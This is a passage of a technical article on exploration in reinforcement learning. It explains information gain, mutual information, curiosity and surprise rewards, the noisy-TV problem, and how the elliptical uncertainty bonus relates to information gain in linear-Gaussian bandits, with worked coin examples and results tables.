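# Information Gain and Uncertainty Bonuses in Reinforcement Learning

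## Background: beliefs, information and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the outcome, receives a reward and revises its behaviour. The agent sees only the outcomes of actions it has taken, so it sometimes has to try an action to learn about it, even when another looks better on present evidence. This is called exploration, while taking the action that looks best is called exploitation. Crude methods explore at random, for instance by picking an arbitrary action one time in twenty. More deliberate methods direct the agent to where it knows little, so they need a way to measure that lack of knowledge. One measure is information gain, the amount the agent can expect to learn. Another is how wrong its estimate of an action's value might be, which is the idea behind uncertainty bonuses.

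### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest setting for the exploration problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of a fixed set of actions, or arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. The agent does not know the distributions, which stay the same in every round, and its choice in one round does not affect the choices available later. In a linear bandit, each arm also has a known list of numbers describing it, called a feature vector φ, and its mean reward is θᵀφ for some unknown vector θ. Pulling one arm therefore gives the agent information about every arm with similar features.

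In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, actions have lasting consequences because they can change the environment's state s. After action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and the agent receives a reward. The new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from s onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. Exploration is harder than in a bandit because the agent may have to pass through many familiar states, which give no reward or new information, to reach one it has never seen.

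Regret measures what all this costs. If arm a pays μ_a on average and the best arm pays μ*, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ (μ* − μ_{Aₜ}),

where Aₜ is the arm the agent chose in round t. Suppose one arm pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.5. Each pull of the worse arm costs 0.1, and an agent that settles on it for good after an unlucky start goes on losing 0.1 a round for ever. Its regret grows in proportion to T. A learner that works has regret growing more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round goes to zero. For an MDP, Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, sum the gap V*(s) − V^π(s) between the optimal value and the value of the agent's current policy over the states it visits. Lu and Van Roy (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, sum a similar gap over episodes, runs of fixed length that each begin afresh. They also average it over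 the environments the agent thought possible at the start, which makes it a Bayesian regret.

An exploration bonus is an extra amount that the agent adds to the reward or value of an action because the action is uncertain or informative. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) write the reward that the agent maximises as r(s, a) + η b(s, a), where r is the environment's own reward, b the bonus and η a scale. Because the bonus is part of the reward, planning takes it into account, and a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one becomes attractive too. A bandit requires no planning, so the agent can simply add a margin to each arm's estimated mean and pull the arm with the highest total. If the margin is a valid confidence width, then with high probability it is at least as large as the error of the estimate, so the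 total is probably no lower than the arm's true mean. The agent is deliberately optimistic, and either the arm turns out to be as good as hoped or the pull helps to correct the estimate. Any exploration bonus has to fade because, as Caron and colleagues point out, a bonus that persists changes the task and can pull the final policy away from the one that earns the most real reward.

### An agent with beliefs

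Let θ stand for the model parameters, the unknown quantities that fix how the environment produces observations and rewards. In a bandit with win-or-lose arms θ is the list of winning probabilities; in an MDP it includes the transition probabilities. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior distribution p(θ) and, after observing y, applies Bayes' rule,

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ),

to obtain a posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. For win-or-lose arms the arithmetic is very light. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a Beta distribution for each arm, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable counts. A success adds one to the first count and a failure adds one to the other. Lu and Van Roy do the same for the rewards of an MDP, and use the Dirichlet distribution, the many-outcome version of the Beta, for its transitions.

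In principle, a Bayesian agent needs no exploration bonus. It can treat its posterior as part of the state and plan over how its beliefs will change. This larger problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the plan that maximises expected reward in it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under the prior. However, as Ma and Lee note, there are usually too many combinations of state and belief to enumerate, and the belief changes with every step. Exploration bonuses are a tractable substitute for this calculation, but which bonus to use remains an open question.

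### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how unsure one is of its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

with an integral in place of the sum when X is continuous. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has entropy ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a certain outcome has entropy zero. For continuous quantities entropy can be negative, which looks alarming but does no harm, because the expressions below use only differences.

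The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same quantity:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes it. The information gain from an observation y is D(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)), where p(θ) is the agent's belief just before the observation and p(θ | y) is its belief just after. This is a realised quantity, which the agent can compute only after observing y.

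Before acting, the agent has to reason about an outcome Y that it has not yet seen. Mutual information does this. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of θ and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(θ; Y) = E ln [ p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y)) ].

Here E denotes an average over both θ and y, under the agent's current beliefs and for a given action. The same number has three useful forms, and it takes only Bayes' rule to get from one to another. Write the joint distribution as p(y) p(θ | y). The p(y) cancels, leaving the average of ln [p(θ | y) / p(θ)]. Averaging over θ for each fixed y gives a KL divergence, so

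I(θ; Y) = E_y D(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)),

the expected divergence from the old posterior to the new. Splitting the logarithm into two terms instead gives

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y),

where H(θ | Y) is the entropy of the new posterior averaged over the possible outcomes. This is the expected drop in the entropy of θ. Finally, write the joint distribution the other way round, as p(θ) p(y | θ). Now p(θ) cancels, and what remains is

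I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ),

the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the entropy it would expect to remain if someone told it θ.

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, set out these equalities and add that the result does not depend on how the model is parameterised, so measuring θ on a logarithmic scale, for example, leaves the mutual information unchanged. But the choice of which quantity θ represents does affect the result. In their example, one sensor is placed to study a substance spreading from an unknown source. The best place for locating the source differs markedly from the best place for predicting the concentration at a chosen spot later on. A reward-maximising agent must also choose what to learn about, since much of what it could learn about its environment may have no bearing on which action yields the most reward.

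The predictive form is often the easiest to compute. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) argue for it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Computing the expected drop in the entropy of θ directly requires updating the posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer, then measuring the entropy of each updated posterior, which may have thousands of dimensions. The predictive form needs only the current posterior and the entropies of Y, which are trivial to compute for a yes-or-no answer.

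### Noise and ignorance

Rearranged, the predictive form splits the agent's uncertainty about what it will see next:

H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(θ; Y).

The term H(Y | θ) is the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even for an agent that knew θ. The mutual information is the epistemic uncertainty, the part due to not knowing θ. Houlsby and colleagues interpret it as disagreement between the plausible values of θ. It is large when each value gives a confident prediction and those predictions conflict. It is zero when every value gives the same prediction, even if that prediction is a 50/50 chance. Caron and colleagues call H(θ | Y) "aleatoric", but that term is the uncertainty about θ that remains after one observation, which further observations can still reduce.

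The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove is right only if it specifies which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the unqualified definition with two inputs. The label at input 0 is always a fair coin flip, and the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner that collects all its data at input 0 learns nothing about the hidden bit, so its uncertainty about the label at input 1 stays at ln 2 nats however much data it collects. All of that uncertainty is epistemic by the mutual-information measure, and one label from input 1 would remove it. A passive learner may never get that label, but an exploring agent can if some sequence of actions leads to input 1.

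Every formula above averages over outcomes using the agent's own model, which may be wrong. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) stress that choosing experiments by expected information works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data. At the extreme, an agent whose prior puts all its weight on one wrong value of θ computes an expected information of zero for every action, which gives it no reason to explore.

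### Adding up information

Information from a series of observations adds up, provided the agent updates its beliefs in between. This is the chain rule:

I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = Σᵢ I(θ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the information an agent expects to gain from the next observation after seeing the earlier ones, averaged over what those earlier observations might have been. Lu and Van Roy include the agent's actions in the history, so the rule also covers an agent that chooses each action based on everything it has seen. A second reading of the same noiseless gauge adds no information. When θ has finitely many possible values, the total cannot exceed H(θ). For example, an agent unsure which of eight equally likely environments it is in can learn at most ln 8 nats (about 2.08), however long it runs.

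### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, and the agent has a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The agent predicts heads on the first toss with probability one half, so the prediction has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If the agent knew θ, the entropy of the toss would be −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). Averaged over the prior, each term is 1/4, so the expected entropy due to noise is 0.5 nats. The remaining 0.193 nats are the information the agent expects to gain about θ from the toss.

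The other two forms give the same answer. After a head, the posterior density is 2θ, and its KL divergence from the flat prior is ∫ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193. By symmetry, a tail gives the same divergence. The prior has entropy 0 and either posterior has entropy −0.193, so entropy also falls by 0.193.

Suppose the first toss was a head. The agent now expects another with probability 2/3. The entropy of its prediction is 0.637 nats, the expected noise is still 0.5, and the second toss carries 0.137 nats of expected information. What it delivers depends on how it lands:

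| Second toss, after a head | Probability | KL divergence from old to new posterior | Drop in entropy of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.072 | 0.239 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.265 | −0.068 |
| Average | | 0.137 | 0.137 |

A tail contradicts what the agent had begun to believe, so it moves the posterior a long way and the divergence is large. It also leaves the agent less sure of the bias than before, so the drop in entropy is negative. The two measures agree on average but can differ for a single outcome. Rainforth and colleagues use "information gain" for the realised drop in entropy, not for the divergence. By the chain rule, the expected information from the two tosses is 0.193 + 0.137 = 0.330 nats under either measure.

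The 0.193 nats are also the amount by which the entropy of the agent's prediction will eventually fall, averaged over the prior. The fall for a particular coin can be very different. If the true bias is 0.5, the entropy ends where it started, at 0.693 nats, and if it is 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.056. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that mutual information is an estimate of how much predictive uncertainty can be reduced, and finds that this estimate can be poor when data are few. In the paper's simple test models, mutual information more closely tracked how much the next observation reveals about θ, which is what an agent has to judge when choosing its next action.

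After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the agent still gives heads a probability of one half, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats. But the next toss is now expected to provide only about 0.005 nats of information about the coin's bias. An agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes would therefore keep tossing the coin forever, while one that seeks information would soon try something else.

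The agent now chooses between the old coin and a fresh one, and is paid for every head. The tradition that began with curiosity rewards gives the agent a bonus for what it expects to learn, which is 0.193 nats for the fresh coin and 0.005 for the old. The other tradition, which leads to the elliptical bonus in linear problems, allows for error in each coin's estimated value by adding a bonus proportional to the uncertainty in that estimate. Measured by the posterior standard deviation, this uncertainty is 0.289 for the fresh coin and 0.049 for the old. Both bonuses favour the fresh coin, the first by a factor of about forty and the second by a factor of about six. This difference raises the question of when the two bonuses are equivalent.

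## Curiosity as a reward for learning

A reward for learning is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it from its own model and observations, whereas an external reward comes from the environment. An early intrinsic reward measured prediction error instead of learning. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) had a neural network predict the agent's next observation and rewarded the agent in proportion to the network's error. The agent sought out situations that the network predicted badly, and the network trained on them. As the errors shrank, the reward fell and the agent moved on. This works if a large error is a sign that there is something to learn, an assumption that Schmidhuber (2005) called optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*.

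### The noise trap

Suppose the agent comes across a television showing static. The network cannot learn to predict the next frame, so its errors stay large and the agent keeps collecting reward in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because a reward for error also rewards noise, which the previous section distinguished from ignorance. If the error is the surprisal, −ln p(y), its expected value under the agent's own beliefs is the entropy H(Y), which includes both. Learning reduces only the ignorance, so in front of a noise source nearly all the reward soon comes from the noise.

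Surprisal and information can differ greatly, as the coin of unknown bias shows. Over 10,000 tosses of a coin that is in fact fair, a surprisal reward adds up to about 6,900 nats, and every further toss adds 0.693. An agent with a uniform prior expects to gain about 4.2 nats of information about the bias from all 10,000 tosses, and 0.00005 from the next one. If the agent had known from the start that the coin was fair, it would have gained no information, but the surprisal would have been almost the same.

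The same problem can arise without randomness if part of the environment follows a rule too complex for the network to represent, because the network's prediction errors there also stay high.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), published the same year, proposed rewarding improvement in the predictor instead. A second network, the confidence module, learns how large the predictor's error tends to be in each situation. Both networks update after every observation, and the reward is the resulting drop in expected error, which is negative if the expected error rises. Static keeps the expected error high but steady, so the reward averages out at about zero. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, so it will cross a region with little reward to reach one where its predictions are likely to improve.

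Schmidhuber used Q-learning, which estimates the discounted future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the test, the agent moved around a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The predictor's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test included no other comparison, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of their error.

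The same paper suggests another reward, for which a third network learns the expected change in the predictor's output. The reward is the size of that expected change. Noise pushes the output up at some moments and down at others, so the expected change is close to zero even when the individual changes are not. If a reward instead averages the sizes of the individual changes, the ups and downs do not cancel, and the agent keeps getting rewarded for noise until the changes themselves become small.

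### Roots in experimental design

Statisticians had faced a similar problem in choosing which experiment to run. In 1956 Dennis Lindley used Shannon's entropy and a prior over the unknown parameter θ to define the information an experiment provides, which is the mutual information I(θ; Y) between the parameter and the data Y. He intended the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes how Lindley's measure became a standard tool for designing experiments and choosing priors. Fedorov's book *Theory of Optimal Experiments* (1972) became a common reference for a related aim, choosing measurements that make the resulting estimates less variable, which is closer to an uncertainty bonus than to a curiosity reward.

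MacKay brought the information criterion to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), which derives three criteria for choosing the next data point, depending on what the data should be informative about. All three assume that the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one, and MacKay thought this might be their main weakness.

An experimenter of this kind can usually pick any measurement at any time, but an agent in an MDP has to reach the state where it can run its next experiment, and each experiment may move it to a different state.

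### Rewarding changes in estimated probabilities

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, joined the two lines of work. Their agent has no external reward, and its only task is to learn the transition probabilities of an MDP. For each pair of state and action it counts the number of tries, c, and the number of times cₖ that the next state was k. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of reaching k is then

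p̂ₖ = cₖ / c.

A standard statistical result bounds the error of such estimates. At a fixed level of confidence, the weighted squared error Σₖ (p̂ₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ is less than a constant divided by c. This suggests trying the pairs with the smallest counts. But some transitions are deterministic, and a rule based on counts alone would keep repeating them after their estimates had stopped changing. Storck and colleagues therefore reward the change that each observation makes to the estimates. With p̂′ for the estimates after the new observation, they give three versions:

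- the sum of absolute changes, Σₖ |p̂′ₖ − p̂ₖ|;
- the absolute change in entropy, |H(p̂′) − H(p̂)|;
- the KL divergence, Σₖ p̂′ₖ ln(p̂′ₖ / p̂ₖ), leaving out any term in which either estimate is zero.

Each version of the reward is zero for a deterministic transition, and the agent uses one of them as its reward in Q-learning. Oddly, the first try of any action gives no reward, because there is no earlier estimate to compare with, and under the third version the first appearance of a new outcome produces a negative reward, because the rule leaves out the one term that would have been positive.

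The smaller test environment has 10 states and 10 actions. In each of the first nine states, nine actions leave the agent where it is and the tenth moves it one state forward. In the last state, every action sends it to one of the 10 states at random, with equal probability. Nearly everything worth learning is therefore in the last state. Storck and colleagues measured the remaining error as the sum of KL divergences between the estimated and true distributions, and reported the two versions of the reward that worked best:

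| Steps | Random search | Reward for change in entropy | Reward for absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204.93 | 204.93 | 204.93 |
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 | 5.30 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Random search is far ahead at first because Q-learning needs time to find the reward. The curious agents overtake random search between 8,192 and 16,384 steps and finish with a third of its error.

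The larger environment has the same layout with 100 states and 100 actions. The entropies of its true transition distributions add up to 460.5 nats, and the score is how many steps the agent takes before the entropies of its estimates reach a given total:

| Goal entropy | Random search | Reward for change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3.0 million | 1.1 million |
| 370 | 29 million | 2.5 million |
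| 459 | 1.6 billion | 26 million |
| 460 | not computed | 68 million |

At a goal of 459, the curious agent is about 60 times faster. The layout explains a gap of this size, because a random agent moves forward on one step in a hundred. After each visit to the last state, it needs about 5,000 steps to get back, while an agent that heads straight there needs about 50.

These are convincing wins over random search, but they do not test whether the method escapes the noise trap. The informative state is also the only unpredictable one, so a reward for prediction error would have sent the agent to the same place and kept it there after the probabilities were known. Storck and colleagues wanted a comparison with stronger methods and named Kaelbling's interval estimation, an uncertainty-bonus method that picks the action with the highest upper confidence limit. They also report that curiosity sped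 up the collection of external reward in one environment and slowed it down in another.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes the 1995 reward as the KL divergence between the agent's prior and posterior. The 1995 paper has neither. It compares two successive estimates of the next-state distribution, and this makes a difference to how fast the reward fades. Storck and colleagues state that all three measures shrink in proportion to 1/c once c is large. That is right for the absolute change and, unless the outcomes are equally likely, for the change in entropy. The KL divergence between successive estimates shrinks faster, as 1/c², because its first-order terms cancel. The KL divergence between successive posteriors over θ does shrink as 1/c. With two outcomes that have so far come up equally often, one more observation gives:

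| Measure | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes in the estimates | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| KL divergence between estimates | 0.0041 | 0.00005 |
| KL divergence between posteriors (uniform prior) | 0.040 | 0.0049 |

The error in an estimated probability shrinks as 1/√c, more slowly than any of these, which matters when a bonus must be large enough to cover that error.

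### Surprise as a change of belief

The Bayesian version of the reward is usually called Bayesian surprise, a term from research on human vision. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) defines surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, which is the realised information gain. This differs from surprisal, which is high whenever an observation is improbable. Any particular frame of static on a screen is extremely unlikely, so its surprisal is very high, but it has no Bayesian surprise for a viewer who knows that the screen shows static, because the viewer learns nothing from it. *VIME*, a later method for neural networks, uses Bayesian surprise as its reward, and *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) contrasts Bayesian surprise with the surprisal that many other methods reward.

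Schmidhuber's later formulation, compression progress, replaces beliefs with code length. The agent stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it. Whenever the compressor improves, the reward is the number of bits the new version saves on the same history. An agent in a dark room soon compresses its history almost perfectly, and an agent watching white noise can never compress its history, so neither keeps earning reward.

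Compression progress includes a kind of learning that a simple statistical model cannot capture. The digits of π look random to a learner that predicts each digit from the few before it, but a short program generates them all, and Schmidhuber counts finding that program as progress. The agent could find it by computing for longer, without any new data. An ideal Bayesian agent gains no information from further computation, because its posterior already reflects everything the data imply. The drawback of compression progress is that the reward depends on which compressor the agent has, and any real compressor is an approximation because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces given data.

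### Planning several steps ahead

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, asked how an agent should act if its only goal is to gain as much information as possible. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards, so this is straightforward only if information gains can be added. The chain rule guarantees that expected gains can be added, although realised gains generally cannot.

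Write p for the agent's prior over θ, p′ for its posterior after one observation and p″ for its posterior after two. For every value of θ,

ln(p″/p) = ln(p″/p′) + ln(p′/p).

Averaging each term over θ using the latest posterior, p″, turns the left side into the total gain since the start and the first term on the right into the gain from the second observation. The last term would be the gain from the first observation if the average used p′, but it uses p″, so for any particular pair of observations the two gains usually don't add up to the total. They do add up on average over what the second observation might be, before it arrives. The agent's possible future posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to its current posterior p′, so the last term averages to exactly the first gain.

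Two tosses of the coin from the previous section show the size of the discrepancy. The first toss lands heads and has a realised gain of 0.193 nats.

| Second toss | Probability | Sum of the two realised gains | Gain from the prior to the final posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.265 | 0.432 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.330 | 0.330 |

After a tail on the second toss, the agent has collected two positive rewards totalling 0.458, but the divergence of its beliefs from the prior has fallen from 0.193 to 0.125 because the second observation partly reversed the effect of the first. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern over 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence from the prior went up and down. The gains from single observations are also erratic. *Mutual Information Surprise*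 (2025) reports simulations in which both surprisal and Bayesian surprise fluctuated without a clear trend when the agent explored pure noise.

Sun and colleagues conclude that information gain works as an additive reward only when the agent is planning ahead. They define a curiosity value q_τ(h, a), the most information that the agent can expect from its next τ actions if it has seen history h and begins with action a. For a single action this is the mutual information I(θ; Y | h, a). For more,

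q_τ(h, a) = I(θ; Y | h, a) + E_y max_{a′} q_{τ−1}(hay, a′),

where hay is the history extended by the action and its outcome. The agent works backwards from the last step, and at each step it weighs what an action reveals now against what it allows the agent to discover afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest value at every step is optimal. It is also expensive, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with τ.

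Without a limit on the number of steps, the value can be infinite. For example, the total information from tossing one coin keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Sun and colleagues therefore discount later gains. They then give an approximation that needs little computation, for an MDP with finitely many states and a Dirichlet prior on each set of transition probabilities. The agent holds its beliefs fixed while planning, treats the expected information gain from each action in each state as a fixed reward, and solves the resulting MDP by ordinary dynamic programming. After each real observation, it updates its beliefs and solves the MDP again.

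This approximation ignores that the gains shrink as the agent collects them, but the error becomes negligible. The expected gain from a state-action pair is less than (S − 1)/(2n), where S is the number of states and n is the total Dirichlet count for that pair, including the prior's. If c is the smallest such count, the curiosity values shrink as 1/c and the approximation error as 1/c². The ratio of the approximate value to the true one therefore tends to 1 as c grows, provided that every state can be reached from every other.

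The accompanying experiment uses 60 states. A corridor of 50 states joins two groups of five, and transitions within each group are random. Moves along the corridor are deterministic, so there is almost nothing to learn there. Sun and colleagues compared four agents over a typical run of 4,000 steps. The agent using dynamic programming gathered information fastest, especially early on. It travelled back and forth between the groups, as did a greedy agent that maximised only the next expected gain. A random agent had trouble getting through the corridor.

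The fourth agent applied Q-learning to realised information gains, much as Storck and colleagues had done, and never left the group of states in which it started. After a few tries, the step into the corridor yielded no more information, so its estimated value fell below that of staying. Q-learning learns the value of a state only by visiting it, so the agent's estimates did not account for the unexplored states at the far end. A planning agent can calculate that those states are worth visiting as soon as its model includes a route to them.

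### Which rewards lead to exploration

All these arguments concern one reward at a time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares several rewards by the evidence an agent would collect if it maximised each one perfectly. Under the paper's criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if a procedure that does not know which environment is the true one can turn the first policy's record of observations into an imitation of the second's. Given enough time, the imitation must come as close as desired in every environment the agent considers possible. A policy is strictly worse than another if the second can imitate the first but the first cannot imitate the second.

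The main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after a delay unknown to the agent, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off the display. The display responds to button presses with digits and colours drawn at random according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent will hear the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chooses.

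Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspects can imitate the display by drawing random digits and colours itself. If it plays instead, it cannot recover the answer that inspection would have given, because after any period of silence the alarm might never ring or might ring later. Any guessing rule will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice each reward favours, and used separate small examples for rewards that need a different set-up:

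| Reward | Example | What the reward-maximising policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus for rarely seen observations | Alarm, 64 steps or more | Play |
| Surprisal | Alarm, any discount | Play |
| Empowerment (the agent's influence on what it will observe) | Alarm, any discount | Play |
| Entropy of the states visited | Three-state MDP | Stay in an uninformative random state |
| Absolute change in belief | Alarm, any discount | Inspect |
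| Absolute change in belief | Four hidden bits | Learn three bits |
| Information gain | Alarm, any discount | Inspect |
| Information gain | Four hidden bits | Learn all four |

The first four rewards favor randomness that the agent already understands, or the agent's ability to produce it. The result for count bonuses applies to a bonus that counts the raw symbols the agent observes. The display keeps producing all four possible symbols, while an agent that chose to inspect sees almost only zeros, and the bonus for seeing a zero soon shrinks.

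The example with four hidden bits shows why the measure of belief change has to give the same total however the learning is divided into steps. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. Learning all four at once reduces 16 equally likely possibilities to one, and the absolute changes in probability add up to 1.875. Each single bit halves the remaining possibilities, for an absolute change of 1, so learning three bits gives a total reward of 3. The agent gets more reward for learning less because it takes more steps. Information gain avoids this problem because, by the chain rule, learning four bits gives 4 ln 2 nats in any number of steps and learning three gives 3 ln 2.

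Information gain fails in its own way in the alarm example. If the agent neither discounts nor stops, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits (1.39 nats), the entropy of the prior that Viteri and colleagues chose. An agent that plays will hear the alarm if it ever rings, and otherwise will gradually become convinced that it never will. Its uncertainty therefore goes to zero on average, and information gain measures only the average reduction. The criterion is stricter because it requires a good answer in every possible environment, including those where the alarm rings much later than the agent has so far waited. Someone who trusts the prior may not consider the tie a failure.

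The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible environments, each with nonzero prior probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain, undiscounted and over unlimited time. They also construct a score with this property for any set of environments, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In a study of 22 small sets of environments, a finite version of the score beat a reward for squared changes in belief 18 times and lost twice. However, they settled on the study's presentation and controls after seeing the cases, and the score had no wins in an earlier benchmark whose test was fixed in advance. All the results in the table describe perfect maximisers, and an agent still learning to maximise its reward may behave differently.

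In some environments, no policy can learn everything. Viteri and colleagues give the example of two hidden bits, where the agent's first action reveals one and leaves the other permanently hidden. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, revealing either one yields ln 2 nats of information. Information gain therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer either bit, even if only one determines which action will later earn the most external reward.

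## The linear-Gaussian case: the elliptical bonus as a function of information gain

If rewards are linear in known features, and both the noise and the agent's beliefs are Gaussian, a bonus for information and a bonus for uncertainty are exact functions of each other.

In a linear bandit with Gaussian noise, an action with feature vector φ pays

y = θᵀφ + ε,

where θ has d components and the noise ε has mean zero and known variance σ². Under the agent's prior, the components of θ are independent and Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. The constant λ is therefore the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and a small λ describes an agent that starts out very unsure.

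### The posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each observation, so the logarithms add. After rewards y₁, …, yₙ from actions φ₁, …, φₙ, the log of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²) [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − θᵀφᵢ)² + λθᵀθ ].

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

−(1/2σ²) [ θᵀVθ − 2θᵀb ], with V = λ Id + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ and b = Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ,

where Id is the identity matrix. Now set θ̂ = V⁻¹b and complete the square:

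−(1/2σ²) (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂).

This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹. The mean is also the ridge regression estimate, which is the least-squares estimate with a penalty that pulls it towards zero.

The rewards affect b, and so θ̂, but not V, so the agent can work out how uncertain it would be after any sequence of actions before taking them. *Lecture 7* (Sadeghi, Linder and colleagues, 2018), from lecture notes on the design of experiments, makes the same point about ordinary least squares, where λ = 0 and the covariance is σ²V⁻¹. In the coin example, the outcomes did affect the agent's uncertainty, since a tail after a head left it less sure of the bias than before.

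### What one more observation teaches

Consider an action φ that the agent might take next. Under the posterior its value θᵀφ has variance σ²φᵀV⁻¹φ. The noise adds σ², so the agent's prediction of the reward is Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ). A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev), so the predictive form of the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | θ), gives

I(θ; Y) = ½ ln[2πeσ²(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ)] − ½ ln[2πeσ²] = ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ).

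Lu and Van Roy reach the same formula from the entropy of θ. The new observation adds φφᵀ to V, which lowers that entropy by half the logarithm of det(V + φφᵀ) / det V. A standard identity for determinants,

det(V + φφᵀ) = det V · (1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ),

does the rest.

The drop in entropy is the same whatever the reward turns out to be. The realised information gain, measured as a KL divergence, does depend on the reward. Write u for φᵀV⁻¹φ, and z for the distance between the reward and its prediction, in predictive standard deviations. The divergence from the old posterior to the new is then

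½ ln(1 + u) + ½ · u/(1 + u) · (z² − 1).

The last term has mean zero because z² has mean 1. When u = 1, the expected gain is 0.347 nats, but the actual gain is 0.097 nats if the reward exactly matches the prediction and 2.347 nats if it is three standard deviations away.

### From an ellipsoid to a bonus

The other tradition asks how wrong the estimate of an action's value might be. Values of θ that are equally plausible under the posterior have the same (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂), and in two dimensions they lie on an ellipse centred on θ̂. A confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ for which

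(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

The ellipsoid's axes point along the eigenvectors of V, and each has a half-length of β divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. The ellipsoid is therefore narrower in directions the agent has measured more often.

An optimistic agent credits each action with the highest value that any θ in the ellipsoid would give it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, supplies that maximum:

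φᵀ(θ − θ̂) = (V^(−1/2)φ)ᵀ (V^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) · β.

The bound is exact, because θ = θ̂ + βV⁻¹φ / √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and attains it. The optimistic value of the action is

θ̂ᵀφ + β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ),

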